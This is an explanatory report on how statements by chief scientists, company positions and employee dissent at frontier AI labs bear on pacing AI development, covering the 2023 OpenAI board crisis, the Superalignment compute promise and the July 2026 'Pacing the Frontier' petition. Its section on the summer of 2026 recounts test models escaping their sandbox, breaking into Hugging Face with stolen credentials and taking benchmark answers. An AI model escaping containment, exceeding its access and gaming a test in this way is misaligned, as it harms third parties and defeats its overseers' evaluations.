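# Chief scientists, company positions on pacing, and internal dissent at frontier AI labs

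## What counts as a company position on the speed of AI development

During 2026, senior scientists at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) said publicly that its development may have to slow down, while their employers kept training and releasing stronger models. Some of these scientists were speaking for their company and some only for themselves, and outsiders often could not tell which. Legislators, investors and customers can hold a company to a position it has taken in its own name, but not to an employee's opinion.

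### Labs, chief scientists and who can commit a company

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, do little else. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and Meta's AI researchers work within the company that owns Facebook, so their heads of research are further from the top of the company.

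A chief scientist has the most say, or close to it, in what a lab researches and which models it trains next. Jakub Pachocki has held the post at OpenAI since 2024 and leads the development of its most advanced systems, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist*, a summary of an interview with the journal Nature. Few people see more unreleased results, so a warning from a chief scientist carries weight. But the chief scientist's authority over research doesn't extend to the whole company. The chief executive can commit the business to a contract, a release date or a pause. The board appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and supervises management. A staff researcher may know a great deal about one part of the work but can't make commitments for the company.

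Job titles are a poor guide to a person's authority at a lab. OpenAI has both a chief scientist and a chief research officer, Mark Chen. Shengjia Zhao is chief scientist of Meta AI. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, but he is also a co-founder, which probably matters more than his title. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's share-sale documents that its founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special class of shares. A chief scientist at another lab may do the same job without that voting power. A more useful category is therefore the chief-scientist-level statement, meaning a public statement by the person who leads a lab's research, or by someone of similar rank, whatever their title.

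A company position is what a company has said in its own name or bound itself to in a policy, filing or agreement. Speakers use the label "personal capacity" to make clear that they do not speak for their employer, but the employer may still have taken a position on the same subject. The personal comments on the July 2026 employee petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), all carry the label, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition as companies. A company position can also appear in a personal essay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes first-person essays on his own website, and one of them, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), announced that Anthropic was committing itself to let outside evaluators work within the company. Pachocki's September essay on OpenAI's site, *An Alien Mind* (2026), falls somewhere between a personal and a company statement, with "I believe"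 in one sentence and "OpenAI will" in another.

### Pacing, and four requests that go by that name

Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance, by slowing, pausing or setting conditions for going on. Amodei wrote that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported a similar definition from Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, in which labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, by choice or because they have to. Neither definition contains a number, so almost any speed could count as paced. It therefore helps to ask what a speaker wants done, by whom and when.

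The mildest request, made in the July petition, is to build the tools for slowing down later. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stressed that the petition asks for mechanisms of future coordination and does not call for any change of speed now. Such tools would include ways for labs to check that their rivals have slowed, which is the purpose Amodei gives for placing evaluators inside labs. People easily mistake this request for a stronger one. On June 4 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, a line that Scientific American quoted in full. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause", although Anthropic had asked only for the option to pause.

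A narrower position is to slow down when a safety test fails. The company names in advance the result that would make it stop, and stops if that result occurs. OpenAI came close to this approach in August 2026, after early evidence suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety.

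A coordinated slowdown now would need several companies, and perhaps governments, to act together. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked for this in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, calling on all frontier labs to set up an agreed pacing framework immediately. One obstacle is that competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support for such reasons. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of October 2025, whose text the Center for AI Safety reprinted, makes a still stronger demand. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This demand falls outside the four because it would forbid a kind of system, regardless of how fast it is developed.

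The last kind of position is the unilateral pause, in which one company stops or delays while its rivals continue. Anthropic did a limited version in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two are compatible if one reads the delay as a late start to a single training run. The usual objection to going further alone is competition. As US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a remark quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, "We can't pause. You can't, because the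 Chinese won't pause."

These requests partly overlap. OpenAI's August pause was also unilateral, since nobody else joined it, but OpenAI had written down the trigger beforehand, while Anthropic's management chose the trigger for its delay at the time. Someone can also favour one request and reject the rest, so a scientist who supports "pacing" may or may not want the next model delayed.

### Recursive self-improvement and safety frameworks

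Much of the worry about speed concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. As each generation speeds up work on the next, progress can accelerate faster than people can test the results. In the strong form, AI designs and trains the next system with little human input; in weaker forms, it writes code and runs experiments under direction. The June post from Anthropic, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, indicated how far the weaker form had gone. Fortune reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. More code is not the same as more scientific progress, but by September Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of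 its growing role in its own development. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share-sale documents, Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails.

A safety framework is a company's written policy linking model capabilities to required safeguards, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, compares the results with thresholds in the policy, and applies the safeguards required at that level. If the safeguards are not ready, the policy may require the company to wait. This is the closest thing most labs have to a standing position on pacing. But the company writes the policy, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the text. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*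 (2026) notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if capabilities outran its ability to control them. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems that "we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard", but OpenAI itself judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

### The summer of 2026

For years, most of the people debating whether to slow AI were outside the labs. In 2026, co-founders and chief scientists joined the debate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traced the change to three disclosures. The first came in April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The second was the June post on self-improvement, and the third, in July, concerned an accident.

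Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent ran on OpenAI models. Its staff had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. To measure the most the models could do, they had weakened the models' usual refusals and left off the filters that block attacks in normal use. The test environment had no direct internet access, only an intermediary server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in, partly with stolen credentials, and took the solutions from its production database.

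Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's team had separately noticed the odd activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) later reported, citing OpenAI's technical report, that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their models also hacked real systems during testing. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal, but he was concerned that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is not a natural advocate of slowing down, but he called the intrusion the first breach he had experienced "viscerally". Within weeks he was talking about the need to pace development.

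### Five questions to put to each statement

Suppose an invented lab, Tarn AI, and one sentence: "We may need to slow the development of our next model."

When the sentence appears in an unsigned post on Tarn's website, "we" means the company. Executives and probably lawyers have read it, and a reader can ask six months later whether Tarn slowed down. If Tarn's chief scientist writes the same words in a thread on a personal account, "we" might mean Tarn or the whole field. The thread could be a considered warning to the public, or one side of an argument that the chief scientist is losing at work. In a securities filing, Tarn is certainly the speaker and is legally exposed if it misleads investors. But there it is using the sentence to warn shareholders that a delay could cost them money, not to promise or recommend anything.

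In October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages list risks. One is that the models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, which "could adversely affect our business". The filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In his essays, Amodei gives the same danger as a reason to slow down.

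Five questions follow, and each case below has to answer them.

1. Where did the statement appear?
2. Who approved it?
3. Did the company endorse it?
4. What did the company then do?
5. What did speaking cost the speaker?

The second question is the hardest to answer from outside, because companies seldom publish their drafts. Occasionally there is a clue, as when Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. The fourth question covers lobbying as well as training and releases. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company's later actions can also make a document out of date. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not pace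 itself unilaterally, apart from admitting evaluators, but about a month later the company delayed its next model. A scientist who repeats what the chief executive already thinks risks very little. A statement that puts the speaker's job or shares at risk is better evidence of sincerity, but that risk doesn't make the statement more likely to be correct.

### How staff voice disagreement

Most disagreement about speed stays inside the company, in meetings and on message boards, and outsiders hear of it years later or not at all. An employee who goes further can make a formal report, putting the concern in writing to a manager, a compliance office or the board, which creates a record. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier labs asked for a verifiably anonymous way to make such reports, according to a summary by AI for Less Suffering.

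Public comment by current employees is rarer and harder to interpret. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems behave as intended) at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He criticized the company publicly and kept his job, so the comment is neither loyal messaging nor a break with the company. A joint letter spreads the exposure among many people, but its wording is usually milder because every signer has to accept it.

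Resigning with a statement is the form of dissent that attracts the most attention. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that same month and wrote of his employer and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Without a statement, the reason for a departure is hard to know. In August, Axios listed four people with senior ethics, safety or alignment roles who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, but such a list cannot show whether any of them left over the speed of development.

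Disclosure to a regulator or the press comes last because the employee has handed over information as well as an opinion, and the company no longer decides what happens to it. This is true even though a regulator may keep a report confidential, in which case fewer people may read it than a resignation thread. Whether the employer may punish the employee depends on whether the report is a protected disclosure, meaning a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation.

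## Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike at OpenAI, 2023 to 2024

In November 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, voted as a board member to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned to the job within a week. Six months later Sutskever left OpenAI, and so did Jan Leike, its head of alignment, who said publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety. In sworn testimony in 2025 and 2026, the directors who fired Altman talked mostly about whether they could believe him, although people often retell these events as a single fight over how fast to build powerful AI.

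### Altman's removal and return

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, who accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's nonprofit mission. Sutskever testified in a deposition in October 2025 and at the trial in May 2026. At the trial, he confirmed that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the deposition, he said he had waited because he needed a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which a run of departures had eventually produced.

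In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever wrote a 52-page document about Altman's conduct at the request of the independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. He sent it only to them, in a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. He also wrote a second memo, about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sutskever had once counted both men as friends and had officiated at Brockman's wedding (Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*).

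On Friday, November 17, the four directors fired Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. Sutskever gave Altman the news. Over the weekend the directors talked with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and said in his deposition that the other directors were "a lot more supportive".

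On Monday, OpenAI staff threatened in an open letter to quit and join Microsoft, the company's main backer, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 people signed at first and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 of 770 employees by the end of the day. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

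Sutskever signed it too, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He later testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the firing. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Sutskever, left the board. Sutskever remained an employee, but people who spoke to Kahn for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) said he never returned to work. He announced his departure on May 14, 2024.

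### Whether the dispute was about speed

Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever, gave the best-known account of the split. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2024), he said that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources for safety, while people like Altman, who were interested in profits, did not. Hinton was not on the board, and even his account concerns money and computing power rather than the pace of releases, since a company can spend heavily on safety research and still release models as fast as it can.

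The directors gave different reasons, none of which was a demand to train models more slowly. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", Fortune reported, and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also cited complaints from two of his senior managers and what she called his manipulation of board processes, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. Sutskever opened his memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

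Safety comes into the case mainly as one of the subjects on which colleagues accused Altman of misleading them. According to the summary in Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that he had been untruthful about whether a new model needed to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed risky releases. The deployment of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the directors, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. These complaints have some bearing on pace, because a safety review can delay a release, and directors who get false information about reviews can't judge whether a release should wait.

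Sutskever's evidence on this point was thin, however. The model in his memo was GPT-4 Turbo, and he said in the deposition that his information about it came from Murati, who had also supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots. He had not checked with the company lawyer whose opinion was in dispute, and he did not know whether the model had gone through review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

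Other parts of his testimony are hard to reconcile with the idea of a safety faction trying to slow the company down. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. He also defended raising money for larger computers. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he told the court, according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). Part of his complaint was about his own position, since he accused Altman of telling him and Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded him as chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

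The best evidence for a link to safety is a remark attributed to Sutskever in *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of Farrow and Marantz's investigation. He reportedly told another director that he didn't think Altman should have "his finger on the button". In court he said, more mildly, that Altman's conduct was not conducive to any grand goal, including safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. He seems to have worried about who would be in charge when very powerful AI arrived, and someone with that worry could still want to reach AGI quickly.

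No court has decided whether the allegations against Altman are true. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. An outside investigation into the allegations produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. Sutskever stood by his reasons but said that the board had rushed the process and taken poor legal advice.

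### Why almost everyone signed the staff letter

The near-unanimous letter was about who should govern OpenAI that week, and its text doesn't show support for Altman's way of running the company or for moving fast. The signers objected to how the board had acted, including its replacement of Murati as interim chief executive after two days. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

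Loyalty was one reason employees signed. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Employees could also see the number of signatures rising. By Monday afternoon, anyone still undecided knew that more than 700 colleagues had signed, including several executives, and that Altman had a good chance of being back in charge by the end of the week. In the final count, all but 23 employees had signed.

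Many employees also had a financial reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman or the speed of research. They held equity, and OpenAI had been preparing a sale that would let them turn some of it into cash. If the company collapsed, the sale would very likely fall through. Threatening to leave was also fairly safe, because Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, according to the letter's text in Data Center Dynamics. Actually leaving could still have lost them money, since a job at Microsoft would not have preserved the value of their OpenAI shares. It is unclear from the signatures how many people reasoned this way, and Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his own equity.

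A few signers and supporters later testified about their reasons, which had little to do with approving of Altman. Murati had called him deceptive, yet she backed his return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Sutskever said he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she expected staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. A researcher who wanted to slow down and an engineer who wanted to speed up could both have signed the letter that Monday, so it is almost useless as a measure of staff views on pacing.

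### The promise of 20% of compute

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had made a promise that did concern the balance between safety and capabilities. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Sutskever and Leike, that would try within four years to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it at very large scale. The team would train this researcher using other AI systems to help judge work too hard for people to check, search it for bad behaviour, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them. This would take a great deal of compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

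The pledge's wording left unclear how the compute would be divided over the four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the pledge covered 20 units, or five a year if the company spread them evenly. Those five units would be a shrinking share of its total as it bought more chips. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or a small amount at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

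OpenAI fell far short on any of the more generous readings of its promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. The team drew on the ordinary budget, which managers reset each quarter, and they routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. daily.dev's summary of Farrow and Marantz's findings, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, gives the team's share as 1 to 2%. Strictly, the company still had three years to deliver, but it disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months, ending the main project for which it had promised the compute.

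Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said that access to chips got worse after the November crisis, when the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another said the shortage had been there from the start, in which case it can't simply have been a punishment for Sutskever's vote. Murati's role makes it hard to divide OpenAI into a safety camp and a profit camp. She supplied the evidence for Sutskever's memo, but Kahn also names her among the executives involved in refusing his team's requests.

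### Leike's resignation

Leike explained his departure in a thread on X on May 17, 2024, three days after Sutskever's announcement and in the same week that OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, also quote him asking the colleagues he was leaving to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing".

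This comes closer to a complaint about pace than anything in Sutskever's testimony, because a company that puts products first will tend to release them before finishing its safety work. But Leike was asking for different priorities and more chips for his team. He did not call for a pause or name a model that OpenAI should have held back.

Altman's first reply, quoted by TheBlaze, was conciliatory: "He's right we have a lot more to do." In a longer response, Altman and Brockman emphasized rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was then developing much more than theoretical work to make future systems safe, which had been the Superalignment team's purpose. OpenAI moved the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs within the company.

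### The five questions, and where both men stand now

Sutskever set out his criticism in a private document that the independent directors had requested. Altman did not know it existed, and the public learned the details mainly through litigation. The board acted on the document by dismissing Altman as chief executive, so for a few days Sutskever's dissent had more official backing than any other at a frontier lab. The company then reversed the dismissal. The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it could not keep the company together without the staff, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Sutskever lost his board seat and his research role at OpenAI. He kept his shares, which he valued at about $7 billion when he testified.

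In his farewell post in May 2024, Sutskever did not criticise OpenAI and wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". The post is weak evidence of what he believed, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. In the deposition he gave a different kind of reason for leaving, "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

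Leike's thread is easier to classify. He posted it on his own account as he left, with no sign that OpenAI had approved it, and Altman accepted part of the criticism while the company closed the team. Leike gave up a senior job and criticised his employer, so his sincerity is hard to doubt. The Superalignment announcement is the opposite case. OpenAI published it on its website as a company commitment, with Leike and Sutskever as the named authors, and then failed to provide the compute.

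Both men signed the July 2026 petition. Leike, now an Anthropic employee, signed alongside the company's chief executive and several co-founders, as Mowshowitz noted, so this time he was agreeing with his employer. Notebookcheck lists Sutskever among the signers. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a rival lab he started after leaving OpenAI. His signature is clearer evidence that he takes pacing seriously than anything he did in 2023, though the signers asked only for the means to slow down later, and signing did not commit his lab to anything.

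## The July 2026 employee petition, Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint request to the US government. The signers included the heads of research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, hundreds of engineers and researchers, and some recruiters and sales staff. The petition was unusual for a staff letter because OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most signers, both backed it within a day.

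### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* is three short paragraphs long. In the first, the signers write that AI could make the future dramatically better but that nobody can guarantee it. They add that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warn that capabilities could then race ahead "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." An employee could sign without sharing the companies' belief about automation, but the warning about losing control is the signers' own claim.

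Pacing the Frontier argues in its second paragraph that industry, government and society may need an "option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It says that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing the whole frontier together do not exist. If this is true, one careful lab can't solve the problem by itself, which is why the signers turn to a government.

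They then ask the US to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing "automated AI development." This is the mildest of the four requests called pacing, because it leaves any decision to slow down for later. It also concerns recursive self-improvement specifically, so it has little bearing on how quickly hospitals or offices adopt existing models. Some coverage described a stronger demand than the one the employees signed. For example, a CNN report carried by ABC7 New York as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opened with staff urging the government "to slow the pace" of development.

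The request begins by citing "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases." Mowshowitz took this as a pitch to the White House, tying the new idea to an existing policy. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that by July, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But controls on releases do little about automated research, since a lab can use an unreleased model internally to build the next one.

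The signers do not describe the tools. Experts who spoke to Nolan compared the idea to nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits because it can verify that the other is complying. One technical approach, which Mowshowitz mentions among research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on the finding that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information about them. An inspector could in principle rerun a sample of a lab's declared work and compare the numbers. A mismatch would suggest that the lab had run something else, but the check could not detect undeclared computing.

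The petition also specifies no trigger for a slowdown, no enforcer and no target speed. An open letter of March 2023, signed by Elon Musk among others, was much more specific. It asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, no lab stopped, and Musk later founded his own lab, as the Chinese technology site Huxiu recalled in its report on the new petition. The 2026 petition asks for far less, but its signers work at the labs, while most of the 2023 signers did not.

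### Organisers, identity checks and anonymous signers

Axios, CNN, Fortune and The Next Web did not name the petition's organisers when they covered its launch. Some group was clearly managing the list of signatures, because an OpenAI employee known online as Roon wrote of having signed under a real name, which the "PTF people" replaced with the pseudonym. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording, but it is unclear who approved it.

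Signers had to verify themselves with a company email address or proof of employment, for which the organisers suggested a photo of a staff badge, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). They could choose whether to publish their names. *Pacing the Frontier* had 867 named and 267 anonymous signers at launch. Each anonymous entry shows only the word "Anonymous" and an employer.

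This method hides signers' identities from the public and their colleagues, and the count is still believable if readers trust the organisers to have done the checks. It protects signers less well from their employer, because a confirmation message to a work address may leave a trace on the company's mail system. An anonymous signer at a small firm such as Imbue, which appears on the list, is also easier to identify because the firm has few employees.

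Just under a quarter of the July signers withheld their names. In February, more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees signed in support of Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and about half of them withheld their names, Engadget reported. People may have felt safer in July because so many executives had signed. But fear of the boss cannot explain all the anonymity, since dozens of Anthropic employees withheld their names even though their chief executive was seventh on the list. Some may have wanted to avoid online harassment or keep the subject out of a future job interview.

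### How large a share of staff signed

Anthropic employees supplied 533 of the signatures at launch, or 47%. Another 330 came from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta, and 18 from elsewhere, including the smaller lab Thinking Machines. The total reached 1,224 the next day, when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Signatures came in slowly after the initial burst.

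To compare the companies, Andrew Trask counted each company's signers on the evening of July 28 and divided by its number of employees on LinkedIn, where people list their own jobs. Mowshowitz reproduced the results.

| Company | Signers at launch | Trask's count that evening | Staff on LinkedIn | Share, using Trask's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
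| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not given | not given | not given |

The order of the companies is probably right, but the percentages are not reliable. In *OpenAI*, an organisation chart for The Information, Palazzolo put the company's staff at roughly 4,500 in mid-July, less than half the LinkedIn figure, which would mean that 7.8% of OpenAI's staff signed. The 4,500 may have been out of date, because Fortune (2026) had reported the same figure in March, along with a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. At 8,000, the share would be 4.4%. Estimates for Anthropic vary just as widely. Huxiu estimated that about one in four employees had signed, which implies a staff of about 2,100.

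LinkedIn headcounts can be too high, because former employees forget to update their profiles and contractors list the client as their employer, or too low, because some researchers have no profile. For Google, the signers and the headcount also cover different groups. The signers include a security officer at Google Cloud, but the headcount of 10,219 is far too small to be the whole company and presumably covers little beyond DeepMind. Trask also counted signers by searching the web page for company names, which can count people twice if they left a comment as well as a signature.

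Even an exact count of signatures wouldn't measure staff opinion, because the signers selected themselves. Most employees didn't sign, but that can't be read as support for going faster, since they may have opposed the text, thought it too weak, disliked open letters or not heard about it in time. Mowshowitz noted that the biggest names had signed at a much higher rate than staff in general, and suspected that the organisers had concentrated their efforts on them. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may partly be due to Amodei's signature, which made it clear to employees that they were welcome to sign. Almost everyone at OpenAI signed the November 2023 letter, but their reasons had little to do with speed, so it is also a poor measure of opinion on pacing.

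### Company endorsements and personal comments

The petition's common text commits its signers to very little. Anthropic endorsed the petition directly, saying, "We support this petition, signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff." The company linked it to its June research on recursive self-improvement and told CNN that the tools should include the ability to slow development.

OpenAI was more careful. It wrote that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. It also wanted the open-source community involved. A few days earlier, Microsoft had organised a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its signers argued that leaving advanced AI to a handful of closed providers increases the risk. OpenAI later signed the letter,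 Willison noted, and Anthropic did not. Support for pacing is compatible with support for open weights, but pacing becomes harder when anyone can copy and modify a powerful model, and OpenAI did not explain how it would address that difficulty.

Neither company promised to slow anything down, but outsiders can now compare each company's lobbying with its endorsement. Lobbying against an international effort of this kind would contradict that endorsement.

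The 70 personal comments at launch cover a much wider range. Leo Gao, a member of technical staff at OpenAI, compared the approach of self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and concluded, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, went further. He wrote that new models arrive every couple of weeks and that efforts to make them safe may not keep up. He thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development," and that it would be prudent to build the necessary trust and infrastructure beforehand.

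Other signers wanted much less. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee, Vie McCoy, wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping," and promised to fight any permanent pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wanted the option to slow down because, he wrote, researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

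Gao's comment was among the most quoted in the press, but it was not the view of everyone on the list. Only about 6% of the launch signers commented. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause."

### What a signature from the top means

According to a notice on the petition's website, signers who comment speak only for themselves, and their employers may disagree. This is accurate for staff researchers, since nobody would mistake Gao's comment about a chain reaction for OpenAI policy. The notice means less for Amodei because, as Anthropic's chief executive, he can commit the company. Anthropic also cited his signature when it endorsed the petition, so his personal view and the company's position were the same on this point. That agreement has little practical effect, however, because the petition contains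 no promise that anyone could hold Anthropic to.

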